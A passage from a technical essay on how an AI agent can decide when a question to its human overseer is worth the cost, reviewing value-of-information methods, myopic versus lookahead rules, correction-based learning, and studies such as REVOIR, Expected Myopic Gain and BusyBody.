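3. Work back through the run. At each point, record what the system would have earned by stopping there, and compare it with the value of continuing, minus the cost of more votes.

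Averaging these figures over many runs indicates whether to stop or continue. Because each simulated run reaches the end, the method can detect a benefit that appears only after dozens of votes. Kamar and Horvitz tested it on 1,000 galaxies with about 44 votes each and a $1 reward for each correct classification. It outperformed searches that looked 11 or 16 votes ahead and two general-purpose simulation methods, which often stopped too early. When a vote cost a hundredth of a cent, it matched the accuracy of collecting every vote while using 54% of the volunteers. But Galaxy Zoo has many volunteers, and their errors are probably more independent than those of one overseer answering repeatedly.

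Powell and Ryzhov describe a simpler correction based on the knowledge gradient, their name for the value of information from a single measurement. The multi-step version computes the value v(m) of repeating a measurement m times and chooses the m with the highest average, v(m)/m. For the missing parcels, this is five answers, with an average gain of 1.62 points per answer. Since a wrong decision costs 10, each answer saves an average of 0.162 per decision, so asking is worth its cost of 2 once the answers inform at least 13 decisions. The agent can ask one question and recalculate after the answer, without committing to all five.

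This calculation assumes that the agent can ask the whole batch of questions. If the overseer will tolerate only two, the value of asking five is irrelevant, and Powell and Ryzhov suggest adjusting the batch size to the number of questions allowed.

Valuing a fixed batch can also underestimate the value of asking, because it assumes the agent asks every question, including those it could skip after seeing the first answers. In the parcel example, no batch has positive net value before the 13th decision, but a plan that can stop early has positive net value from the sixth. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, a batch with positive net value is therefore enough reason to start asking, but a negative value for every batch doesn't prove that the agent should act without asking.

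### Guarantees for short-sighted selection

There is also evidence that looking only one question ahead is often good enough. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Anthony Gorry, in which doing so did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, and a 1990 proof by Jayant Kalagnanam and Max Henrion that looking one question ahead is optimal when utility is linear and hypotheses determine test results with certainty. An overseer whose answers are always right would be closer to that case than the hurried overseer.

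*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives the best-known general guarantee for an agent that chooses greedily, always asking the question with the highest expected benefit. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of each question never increases as the agent learns more. If extra answers also never reduce the total benefit, then for a fixed number of questions, the greedy agent achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible strategy's expected benefit.

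The guarantee doesn't cover the parcel example. The first answer is worth 0, but after an answer of "B", a second one raises the chance of being right by 6.8 points, which violates the condition. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) identifies a common cause. Adaptive submodularity can fail when the benefit involves a maximum, and the value of a decision is the maximum over the available actions. Kamar and Horvitz argue that such guarantees are often irrelevant in practice because separate pieces of evidence can reinforce one another. Golovin and Krause prove that, without adaptive submodularity, no efficient method can guarantee a result anywhere near the optimum in general, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

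They do show that the property holds if progress is measured by how much probability the answers remove from hypotheses they rule out. An agent using this measure wouldn't stall just because its preferred action stayed the same. But an answer that is right 70% of the time never rules anything out completely. Eliminating hypotheses also isn't valuable in itself, so the agent would still need to decide when more certainty is no longer worth the overseer's time.

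Most of these guarantees apply to choosing a fixed number of questions. They don't directly determine whether asking is worthwhile, because 63% of the best possible benefit may not cover the cost. If the best ten questions bring a benefit of 10 and cost 8 in total, the ideal strategy gains 2, while a greedy strategy that achieved a benefit of only 6.3 at the same cost would lose 1.7.

With diminishing returns, however, the single-question rule does stop the agent at the right time. Suppose the agent counts the benefit to all later decisions and finds that no single question is worth asking on its own. If benefits can only fall as the agent learns more, no later question will be worth asking either, so no sequence of questions can be worthwhile. The rule fails for the missing parcels because the second answer can be worth more than the first.

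Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, prove a stronger result for a narrower setting. Their agent wants to learn one unknown quantity from several sources, each of which mixes that quantity with other unknowns and normally distributed noise. A fixed number of observations is available in each period. The short-sighted strategy chooses whichever observations most reduce the agent's current uncertainty about the quantity it cares about. Liang and colleagues show that this strategy is:

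- optimal from the start if the agent can make enough observations per period;
- optimal from the start, with any number of observations, if learning from one source doesn't change the relative value of the others;
- almost always what the optimal strategy turns into after a finite number of periods.

An earlier version, *Optimal Learning from Multiple Information Sources* (2017), gives a simple example. One source reports the unknown quantity plus a constant bias, and a second reports only the bias. On its own, the second source reveals nothing about the unknown quantity. But a short-sighted agent starts with the first source, and then learning about the bias becomes valuable. The agent goes on to alternate between runs of observations from each source, and this order is exactly optimal.

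The strategy can fail early on if sources strongly complement each other. In one case with three sources, the best set of six observations doesn't contain the best set of five, so an agent that chose the best five can't reach the best six by adding one more. But the agent's remaining uncertainty, measured by variance, is only about 1% higher than it could have been. Such complementarities fade over time, because the agent learns enough about each unknown for the sources to become nearly independent.

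These results depend on learning being separate from acting. The agent sees no payoffs until the end, and it can use its fixed number of observations only to learn. Liang and colleagues also consider an agent that pays for observations and chooses how many to make. Choosing sources short-sightedly remains optimal under the first two conditions, but they warn that choosing the number of observations that way probably isn't. An agent in their setting could therefore choose each question by its immediate effect on uncertainty and look ahead only to decide how many to ask.

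## When looking ahead changes little or argues for fewer questions

The proof that short-sighted agents ask too little assumes that an agent learns nothing from acting. That assumption is false with many overseers, because they check the agent's work and correct it when it goes wrong. The agent then learns from acting, without having to ask a question.

To include corrections in the recursion, write z for whatever the agent hears after taking action a, which may be an objection or nothing at all. The value of acting becomes

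Act = V(b) + γ · Σ P(z | a, b) · W(n − 1, b|z)

Suppose the shop's overseer reviews every refund each evening and objects to every wrong one. An objection means the policy is to refuse, and silence means it is to approve. The agent therefore knows the policy by the next morning whether or not it asked, so the future terms in Ask(q) and Act cancel. This leaves VoI(q) − c, so the one-step rule is exactly right. For the daily refunds, the total expected loss is 1 for acting and waiting for a correction, compared with 2 for asking. Even if a correction takes as much of the overseer's time as an answer, there is only a 10% chance that the overseer has to write one, which raises the loss from acting to 1.2.

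### Errors that nobody notices or can undo

The result changes quickly if the overseer misses some mistakes. Suppose the overseer notices each wrong refund with a fixed probability, and the agent never asks. If the policy is to refuse, the agent goes on losing 10 a day until the overseer catches one of its mistakes. The expected losses over 100 decisions, leaving out the time spent on corrections, are:

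| Chance that the overseer notices a wrong refund | Expected loss if the agent never asks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 63 |
| 0% | 100 |

Asking on the first day costs 2, so it is better whenever the overseer would notice fewer than half the mistakes. An agent that follows the one-step rule doesn't ask in any of these cases. The shop's agent can't rely much on corrections, because a customer who wrongly receives a refund has no reason to complain.

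*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding-assistant sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code, the most common assistant in the data, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, as classified by a language model. The paper also found that users typically caught errors only when they inspected the output. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines that users accepted into their projects, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. Frequent objections to visible faults are therefore weak evidence that users will notice less visible ones.

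A correction can also arrive too late to help. The future terms cancel only if asking and acting leave the agent with the same belief and in the same situation. Suppose a wrong first step loses 10 at once and another 15 through later steps that build on it. An agent that acts on a 90% belief then loses 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 lost by asking. An agent that counts only the immediate 10 expects to lose just 1, so it will act, and being told about a mistake afterwards won't recover the other 15.

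Gulati and colleagues express this as a limit on what late information can be worth. If C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, then

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

How fast the limit falls depends on the information. In the tool-use tasks described earlier, success fell sharply when the agent learned its goal late. When it instead lacked an input, such as which data source to use, its chance of at least one success in three attempts was 46% if the information came a tenth of the way through, 36% if it came halfway, and 33% if it never came. An agent can often find a data source by exploring, whereas a wrong goal affects everything it does.

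Late clarification was more useful in code repair. Agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The difference may be because code is easy to rewrite. However, some of these tasks took only one action, so early and late clarification came at the same moment.

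Where an agent can start again, corrections may be worth more than answers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares clearer instructions before a task with a second attempt after a simulated user has explained what went wrong:

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retry after an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 68% | 73% |
| Claude | 70% | 73% | 77% |
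| Kimi | 51% | 56% | 73% |

Part of the gain came from having another try, since Kimi still reached 62% when feedback was limited to success or failure. The simulated user could also see the test results, so it knew when a task had failed, which a busy overseer may not.

### Weighing a question against a correction

An agent can make this comparison explicitly. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, does so for requests with several possible meanings. For example, a user who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The agent could ask which one, or it could answer for the 1947 film and let the user object. REVOIR computes two values:

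- **Acting:** the expected quality of the answer, plus the expected quality of a second answer if the user corrects the first, minus the burden of reading and writing these messages.
- **Asking:** the expected value of acting once the user has replied, minus the burden of the question and the reply.

The agent asks only if the second value is higher. To estimate these values, a language model proposes five interpretations of the request, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates how a user who meant each one would respond. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to one minus the weight of the most likely interpretation. This shortcut in effect assumes that the user will object whenever that interpretation is wrong.

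The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version the conversation ended with the agent's first answer. In the other, the user could correct it up to five times. The researchers also varied how many words a message could contain before it counted as a burden. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the average numbers per conversation were:

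| Free words per message (agent / user) | Questions, no corrections possible | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections | Questions plus corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

The possibility of correction roughly halved the number of questions. It also reduced the total number of clarifications the user had to give in six of the seven settings, but increased it in the strictest one. An agent that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold asked more questions when correction was possible, 9.9 instead of 3.9. REVOIR's answers improved slightly when the user could correct them, from about 0.54 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usable range of scores was narrow, since answering without any clarification scored 0.49 and rephrasing the correct answer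 scored 0.62.

REVOIR's results were stronger on ADAPT, a simulation in which an agent cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The agent could ask questions only before it started cooking, and nobody corrected it afterwards. With examples of other users' preferences to draw on, REVOIR chose its questions well enough to outperform models that asked many more, at least for these simulated users. It satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen before, after about two questions, compared with 43% after about ten questions for a model specially trained to ask and 51% after 22 for one that asked at every opportunity.

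Ordinary reasoning models that decided for themselves whether to ask clarifying questions asked fewer as the researchers increased their reasoning effort. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few at any setting above "low", and its answers improved little and unevenly. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether it understood the request. But a model can also do well while asking less. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every interactive method by giving long answers that covered several interpretations. The scoring didn't penalize length, but a user might also prefer reading a slightly longer answer to being asked a question.

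How far REVOIR's results apply to real overseers depends on how attentive they are. In one test, the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the clarification requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the best answers when it had only one attempt. But these dismissals replaced the user's clarifications, so the test doesn't cover a user who accepts a wrong answer without noticing. REVOIR also looks only one correction ahead and counts only the benefit to the current request, which leaves out what the agent learns from a correction for later requests.

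### A limited number of questions

The proof also assumes that the agent can ask an unlimited number of questions. Suppose instead that it has one question left, and that asking it lowers its reward by 2. The answer would be worth 3 today or 10 tomorrow, when a more important case arrives. An agent that follows the one-step rule asks today, because 3 is more than 2, and gains 1 instead of the 8 it would gain by waiting until tomorrow.

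The agent corrects the rule by adding the value of keeping the question to the query cost. Here it should ask today only if the answer is worth more than 2 + 8 = 10. If tomorrow's important case arrives only with probability p, and the question would otherwise go unused, keeping the question is worth 8p, so asking today is better when p is below 12.5%.

The same reasoning applies over longer periods. Suppose the agent can ask one question in ten days. Each day's answer is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 10, and the agent learns the amount only that day. Under the one-step rule, the agent asks the first time the value exceeds 2, for an average gain of 4.0. The best plan starts with a threshold of 8.5 and lowers it to 7.8 by the fifth day, 5.2 by the ninth and 2 on the last, for an average gain of 6.6.

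These examples assume that an answer helps with only one case. If one answer would settle every later case, saving the question only gives the agent less time to use the answer. A limit on questions is therefore a reason to wait only when the agent expects to have a more valuable question later.

### Tired overseers and changing wishes

Fatigue has a similar effect to a limit, because each question raises the cost of later ones. Suppose the increase is 0.5 for every later question. A question worth 3 at a cost of 2 appears to gain 1 on its own. But if the agent is going to ask four more, this question also adds 2 to their combined cost, for a net loss of 1. Fatigue can also make answers less reliable, and so worth less.

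The overseer's fatigue is mainly a reason to skip marginal questions. Asking for a refund policy that will apply a hundred times is worth far more than the fatigue it causes. If the overseer recovers overnight, the agent also has a reason to spread its less urgent questions over several days.

Changes in what the overseer wants directly reduce the future value of an answer. Suppose there is some chance each day that the shop's overseer resets the refund policy without telling the agent, and that each new policy again has a 90% chance of being to approve. By the single-question rule, an answer that would save 100 over a hundred days under a permanent policy saves about 35 if the daily chance of a change is 1%, and about 4 if it is 10%. Once the chance exceeds about 21%, the answer saves less than its cost of 2, and the agent should not ask, as the one-step rule prescribes. At moderate rates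 of change, the agent should still ask, but it must also discard outdated answers and ask again.

Over a short period, most people's wishes are probably stable enough for an answer to keep its value. Baumann and colleagues classified users as changing their goals midway in 4.6% of the coding sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. Forgetting can limit an answer's future value more than changing wishes do. If an agent loses its memory after each session and handles one refund per session, the one-step rule is correct even if the overseer's policy never changes.

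### Pricing one question for all later decisions

Fatigue also weakens the case for relying on corrections. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, start from the observation that tired or distracted operators can't be counted on to volunteer what an agent needs to know. Their method, Expected Myopic Gain (EMG), is a single-question rule for agents whose actions lead from one situation, or state, to another. The agent's belief covers either where its actions lead (transitions) or how good each state is (rewards). Before asking, the agent does the following:

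1. It finds the best policy under its current belief. A policy here is a complete plan that gives an action for every state.
2. For each possible answer, it updates the belief and finds the best policy again.
3. It computes how much more the new policy would earn than the old one, judging both by the updated belief.
4. It averages these gains over the answers it expects and subtracts the query cost. If the best question has a positive result, it asks that question.

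In symbols, if π is the old policy, π_y is the best policy after answer y, and J(π, b) is the total payoff expected from π under belief b, the gain before subtracting the cost is

EMG(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) · [J(π_y, b|y) − J(π, b|y)]

Judging both policies by the updated belief matters when an answer is bad news. If the agent learns that every route is more dangerous than it thought, its expected payoff falls, but it can still gain by switching to the safest route.

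The calculation is "myopic" only in ignoring later learning; it does count the answer's benefit to every later action. Cohn and colleagues prove that it selects the best question under two conditions. The first is that the agent can ask exactly one question, in its current state, and the second is that it keeps the policy it chooses on hearing the answer. *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) instead states the second condition as the agent learning nothing more from any source.

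Cohn and colleagues tested the method in two small worlds. In the "tree", the agent makes two moves and ends in one of four final states. In the "grid", it crosses nine cells to reach a goal while avoiding two harmful ones. The simulated overseer always answered correctly. For comparison, the researchers picked a question at random, and also found the fixed question that turned out best on average across thousands of randomly generated worlds. They then repeated the test with two questions, with the agent choosing each by EMG. The average improvements in payoff were:

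| World and type of question | Random question | EMG question | Best fixed question | Two EMG questions | Best fixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, transitions | 0.0137 | 0.0202 | 0.0203 | 0.0386 | 0.0379 |
| Grid, transitions | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Tree, rewards | 0.0530 | 0.0576 | 0.0586 | 0.0960 | 0.0968 |
| Grid, rewards | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 2.31 | 2.13 |

Choosing two questions one at a time worked about as well as choosing the best fixed pair, and in two cases worked better, because the agent could adapt its second question to the first answer. The researchers couldn't compute the best adaptive plan, so the agent may still have fallen well short of it. Two questions were never worth more than twice as much as one, so the increasing returns from the missing-parcel example didn't appear. This is probably because the answers were perfectly reliable.

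In a later study, *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh found a case where choosing one question at a time did worse. The agent asked what the overseer would do in a given state of a larger grid. They compared EMG with a simpler rule that asks about the state where the agent is least sure of the overseer's choice. EMG always selected the better first question, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the simpler rule had overtaken it by the fourth. EMG generally did better at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.999.

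EMG estimated a question's value less accurately when the agent also learned from other sources. In the tree, it valued the agent's best question about transitions at 0.0212, close to the measured benefit of 0.0202. When the researchers also gave the agent the answer to one randomly chosen question, without warning, its own question added only 0.0164, and with two extra answers only 0.0121. With a penalty of 0.015 for asking, the agent would have been right to ask with no extra answers or one, but wrong to ask with two. EMG still picked nearly the best question each time, so the error affected only whether to ask at all. This was a mild test because the extra answers were random. If the agent were certain to learn the same fact before it needed it, the question would be worth nothing, but EMG would still value it at 0.0212.

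### When it pays to wait

An agent that can choose when to ask may also do better by moving before it asks. In the tree, the best question about transitions that the agent can ask before its first move concerns one of the two branches. The answer doesn't affect that move, and the agent has about an even chance of ending up on the other branch, where the answer is useless. If it moves first, it can ask about the branch it has reached.

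Cohn and colleagues turned this into a waiting rule. The agent works out its best next action for each possible answer to its chosen question. If that action is the same for every answer, it acts without asking and then reconsiders. In the grid, waiting raised the value of a question about transitions from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent could first find out which harmful cell it had strayed towards. Asking at a random moment also helped, but only raised the value to 0.750. For questions about rewards, the waiting rule made no difference (1.23 with or without it), and asking at a random moment reduced the value to 1.18. Knowing which cells are good or bad helps the agent choose its route from the start.

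The waiting rule allows the agent to ask about refund policy early, because the answer can change what it does with the first customer. The rule assumes that the overseer will be available later and will answer at once. If a reply takes an hour, the agent has to ask an hour before it needs the answer.

Cohn also points out that the agent could ask a long series of nearly worthless questions, because it stops to ask if even one possible answer, however unlikely, would change its next action. Requiring each question to have a minimum value would prevent this, but the agent would need a query cost measured on the same scale as its payoffs. Cohn considers setting that cost the main difficulty and leaves open the general problem of when to ask.

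## Estimating how much an answer will improve the model of the overseer

To use Expected Myopic Gain, an agent needs to know what each possible answer would imply for its later decisions. An agent that learns from examples has to estimate this. Suppose the shop's agent predicts the overseer's verdicts with a statistical model trained on past requests. A new answer adds a training example, and most of the answer's value comes from better predictions about requests the overseer never sees.

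Active learning, a branch of machine learning, studies which examples a person should label. Its usual methods rank questions by how much the model would learn from the answers. This is easier to compute than how much the answers would improve decisions, but it can favour the wrong questions.

### Criteria that measure learning

The simplest criterion, uncertainty sampling, selects the case whose answer the model is least able to predict. Another, expected information gain, selects the question whose answer reduces uncertainty most on average. It measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, H, which is zero when the agent is certain and highest when it considers all possibilities equally likely:

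EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y | q, b) · H(b|y)

Neither criterion accounts for how much a wrong decision loses or how often the decision comes up. Suppose the shop's agent is 90% sure of the policy on daily refunds, which it will apply a hundred more times, and 50% sure of the policy on lost gift cards, which it will apply once. Each wrong decision loses 10. Both criteria favour asking about gift cards, because that answer removes 1 bit of uncertainty, compared with 0.47 bits for refunds. But the answer about refunds saves an expected 100, while the answer about gift cards saves 5.

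An answer can also be informative without changing any action. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but couldn't help with this choice, while asking about an arrival deadline could settle it.

Expected information gain assigns the same value to the answer about airlines whether the traveller flies every week or never flies again. An agent with many decisions ahead has to estimate how much the answer would improve the decisions it expects to face.

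*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) explains that replacing entropy in the formula for expected information gain with the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve gives the value of information. Expected information gain is the special case in which the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the truth. In that case the agent's only task is to state probabilities, and few overseers want only that from an agent.

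Their experiments show how much a mismatch can matter. In one, a program chose 25 points at which to measure an unknown curve. It used either a criterion for ordinary squared error or one for a weighted error, which counted mistakes much more heavily where the curve was high:

| How the program chose points | Ordinary error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce ordinary error | 0.34 | 107 |
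| To reduce weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each criterion did best on its own measure. On ordinary error, choosing points for the wrong purpose was worse than choosing them at random.

In *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making*, Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues (2021) propose a partial correction. In their example, a doctor is choosing a treatment for one patient, and the most informative case to label may improve predictions only for a treatment that has almost no chance of being best. They therefore measure only the information gained about which decision is best. This criterion would rule out the question about airlines, but it still gives a high value to resolving a choice between two options with nearly equal payoffs, where a mistake would hardly matter.

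An agent that judges questions by how much it will learn can also ask unnecessary ones. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compares REVOIR with a version that used information gain and with one that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. When the agent's first answer ended the conversation, both alternatives gave answers about as good as REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

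### Pricing an answer by the decisions it improves

To measure how much an answer will improve decisions, a program must estimate how the model will behave after receiving it. It can do this by retraining the model on each possible answer in turn. *Selective Supervision* (Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu, 2007) applied this method to a program that classified 207 voice messages received by one person. Labelling a message cost one cent per second of its length, and a classification error cost $10. The program chose the message whose label was expected to save the most across the whole collection, after subtracting the cost of labelling it.

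After 20 such choices, the program could tell whether a caller was personally close to the recipient with 72.9% accuracy, compared with 67.8% when it chose labels at random. The total cost was $519 instead of $635. Kapoor and colleagues report that choosing labels by value also did better than uncertainty sampling or an information-based criterion. Accuracy at detecting urgent messages, however, was 53.2% whether the program chose labels by value or at random. They suggest that the features didn't separate urgent messages from the others, in which case no choice of labels would have helped much.

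That collection was fixed, but an agent in use faces a continuing stream of decisions. In *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2007) adapted the method to BusyBody, a Microsoft Research system that predicts whether a computer user is too busy for an interruption. BusyBody monitors typing, mouse movements, open windows, calendar entries and nearby conversation. Another program uses its predictions to deliver or hold back incoming alerts. To learn, BusyBody occasionally opens a window asking whether the user is busy, which is itself an interruption. The user has the overseer's role here because the system tries to predict the user's answers.

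Before asking, the system estimates the value of the answer as follows:

1. It collects the cases that the user has already labelled, along with a buffer of recent unlabelled cases. Together they represent the situations it expects to face later.
2. It computes how much its decisions save per alert, on average over these cases, compared with delivering every alert at once. Since it doesn't know whether the user was busy in the unlabelled cases, it uses the model's own probabilities.
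3. It imagines that the user answers "busy", adds the present case to the training data with that label, retrains the model and computes the average saving again. It then does the same for "not busy".
4. It averages the two results, weighting each by the probability that the current model gives to that answer.
5. It multiplies the expected increase in the average saving by the horizon, which is the number of future alerts, and subtracts the expected query cost. If the result is zero or more, it asks.

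If S is the average saving per alert now, S_new is the expected average after the answer, and k is the horizon, the value of asking is

VOP(k) = k · (S_new − S) − c

Kapoor and Horvitz call this the value of probing. Here k is a number of alerts, whereas earlier it stood for carry-over. The formula is a rule for a single question.

Retraining also lets the system estimate carry-over, which the agent in the refund examples had to know in advance. The average saving changes noticeably if a "busy" answer during a video call would change the predictions for many similar moments in the buffer. If the situation is unlike any other, the average hardly changes and the answer has little value beyond the present.

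### What the horizon does

Kapoor and Horvitz note that a large k tends to make the system ask many questions early on, while a small k makes it reluctant to ask. This effect can be strong with the penalties they use. Delivering an alert or asking a question carries a penalty of 8 if the user is busy and 1 if not. Holding back a non-urgent alert carries a penalty of 4, because the user sees it late.

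With these losses, asking about the present alert is always worse than delivering it without asking. If the user is busy, delivering the alert incurs a loss of 8, while asking and then holding it back incurs 8 + 4 = 12. If the user is free, delivering incurs a loss of 1, while asking and then delivering incurs 2. Under the one-step rule, the system would therefore never ask, however uncertain it was, and the model would never receive a label.

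The value of probing avoids this only if the horizon is long enough. Suppose an answer would raise the average saving by 0.05 per alert, and the user is equally likely to be busy or free, so that the expected query cost is 4.5:

| Horizon (k) | Benefit counted | Net value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −4.45 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −4.0 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 400 | 20 | 15.5 |

If the system will handle 400 more alerts, setting k = 1 leaves out more than 99% of the answer's benefit. The system would then decline to ask a question worth more than four times its cost.

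A large horizon k encourages early questions because the model usually has most to learn when it has few examples. Later answers add less to the average saving, until even a large k doesn't justify another query. The horizon should also shrink as the system works through its alerts. If k stays at its initial value, the system will value an answer near the end as though all the alerts were still to come, and may ask too many questions.

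### A simulation with two users

Kapoor and Horvitz tested the method on two weeks of recorded activity from a program manager and a software developer. Both had already labelled many moments as busy or not busy, so the researchers could simulate the answer to each question. They treated every alert as non-urgent, set k to the length of the whole sequence and kept a random 20% of each person's data for testing.

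They compared the method, with and without the buffer of unlabelled cases, with two simpler policies. One asked about half of all cases at random. The other asked whenever the model gave a probability between 30% and 70% that the user was busy. The net gain below is relative to delivering every alert, after subtracting the cost of questions:

| Policy | Manager: questions | Manager: accuracy | Manager: net gain | Developer: questions | Developer: accuracy | Developer: net gain |
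|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of probing, with buffer | 6 | 67.9% | 100 | 3 | 92.3% | 66 |
| Value of probing, no buffer | 12 | 63.0% | 42 | 3 | 84.6% | 59 |
| Most uncertain cases | 88 | 66.7% | −371 | 24 | 80.8% | −79 |
| Random | 169 | 59.3% | −812 | 36 | 69.2% | −200 |

Most of the losses come from the cost of asking questions, which neither simple policy takes into account, so both are easy to beat on net gain. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of labels. With 6 random labels for the manager and 3 for the developer, accuracy was 59.3% and 50%, well below the 67.9% and 92.3% in the table. Choosing labels by their value therefore seems to have helped beyond the saving from asking fewer questions.

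The evidence is thin, though. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 81 cases for the manager and 26 for the developer. If those sizes are right, the method classified 55 of the manager's cases correctly after 6 questions, while uncertainty sampling classified 54 correctly after 88 questions. For the developer, the method classified 24 cases correctly and uncertainty sampling classified 21.

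The simulation also shows that a system with a long horizon doesn't have to ask many questions. The system counted benefits over the whole sequence but stopped asking after a handful of answers, because it estimated that more labels would improve its decisions too little to justify asking.

### Setting answers aside and recalling them

Some outdated answers become useful again. During the Christmas season, the shop's overseer may accept late returns that they would normally refuse. If the agent's model has no information about the season, those rulings will distort its predictions in January. But if the agent deletes them, it will have to ask the same questions again next December.

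Kapoor and Horvitz (2007), in *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*, give the system a way to handle this. After deciding whether to ask a new question, it reviews the answers it already has:

- **Forgetting:** For each answer in use, the system estimates the cost of errors on recent cases with and without that answer. If the cost is lower without it, the system sets the answer aside but keeps a copy.
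- **Recalling:** For each answer it has set aside, the system makes the reverse comparison. If using the answer again would lower the cost, the system returns it to the training data.

Recalling an old answer lets the system adapt to a familiar situation without interrupting the user. In an artificial test where the data alternated between two patterns every 20 cases, the system with forgetting and recall asked 5 questions and classified 96.8% of cases correctly. Without them, it asked 9 questions and classified 94.5% correctly.

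The researchers again used recorded data from a program manager and a developer, but with a simpler model and different costs. Forgetting and recall reduced questions from 109 to 35 for the manager and from 39 to 12 for the developer. Total costs, including errors, fell by about half. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 68.3% for the manager but fell from 89.0% to 85.6% for the developer. The researchers measured accuracy only on cases where the system hadn't asked, so the methods were tested on somewhat different cases.

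A system that can forget answers may discard correct ones. It judges each answer by its model's probabilities, and the expected loss from errors is lower when the model is more confident. An answer that contradicts earlier ones makes the model less confident, so the system may forget it even if it is correct. For an agent that follows an overseer, such an answer may be the only sign that the agent has misunderstood what the overseer wants.

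### Two weeks in an office

The same researchers tested these methods with real users in a field study. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, recruited 44 colleagues, including developers, researchers and managers, and analysed data from the 37 who completed the study. They assigned participants at random to one of four policies for two weeks:

- **Random:** The system asked at random times, four times an hour unless the user changed the rate.
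- **Uncertainty:** It asked when the model's probability that the user was busy lay between 25% and 75%.
- **Value of probing:** It asked when the expected benefit exceeded the query cost.
- **Value of probing with recall:** It did the same, but could also set answers aside and recall them.

For the last two policies, mistaking a busy user for a free one cost $2, and the reverse mistake cost $1. A question cost $2 if the user was busy and $1 if not. To measure accuracy, the system asked everyone two extra questions an hour at random. Leaving those out, the average results were:

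| Policy | Questions by end of week 1 | Questions by end of week 2 | Accuracy after week 1 | Accuracy after week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of probing with recall | 35.9 | 36.0 | 67.4% | 69.8% |
| Value of probing | 145.8 | 169.1 | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| Uncertainty | 172.4 | 207.6 | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| Random | 174.1 | 256.2 | 63.1% | 65.8% |

With recall, the system almost stopped asking after the first week. The ten people who used this policy were asked only one question in total during the second week, which raised the average by 0.1. The system also asked at better times, with users answering "busy" to 47% of its questions, compared with 73% under random probing. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated its annoyance at 4.9, compared with 7.4 for random probing, although both ratings include the effect of the extra questions.

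The policy without recall was the most accurate, but it asked more than four times as many questions. The paper describes the policies' accuracy as similar and doesn't report a test of the differences. If the lead of 1.2 percentage points after two weeks was real, it could have been worth the extra 133 questions over a long enough horizon. Each question cost at least $1 and each error at most $2, so the extra accuracy would have to apply to at least 5,600 later decisions to pay for itself.

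The concentration of questions in the first week fits the argument for asking early, but counting future benefits may not be the cause. Random probing also slowed, from 174 questions in the first week to 82 in the second, so other factors must have reduced the number of questions. Uncertainty sampling slowed more sharply, from 172 to 35, without estimating future benefits. Any policy that asks when the model is unsure will tend to ask less as the model improves.

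The horizon in the field study was also short. Kapoor and Horvitz set both the horizon and the buffer to 30 minutes of data, whereas their simulation used the entire sequence. Neither study varied k or included a one-step rule. The studies show that weighing a query's benefits against its drawbacks can work much better than asking at random or whenever the model is unsure, but they don't show how much of that advantage came from looking ahead.

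Of the 36 participants who answered a survey afterwards, 24 thought the system would be better if it asked questions only during a training phase of a few days. Twenty-two thought the effort of training would be worthwhile if the system then interrupted them less.

### When the model misjudges its own mistakes

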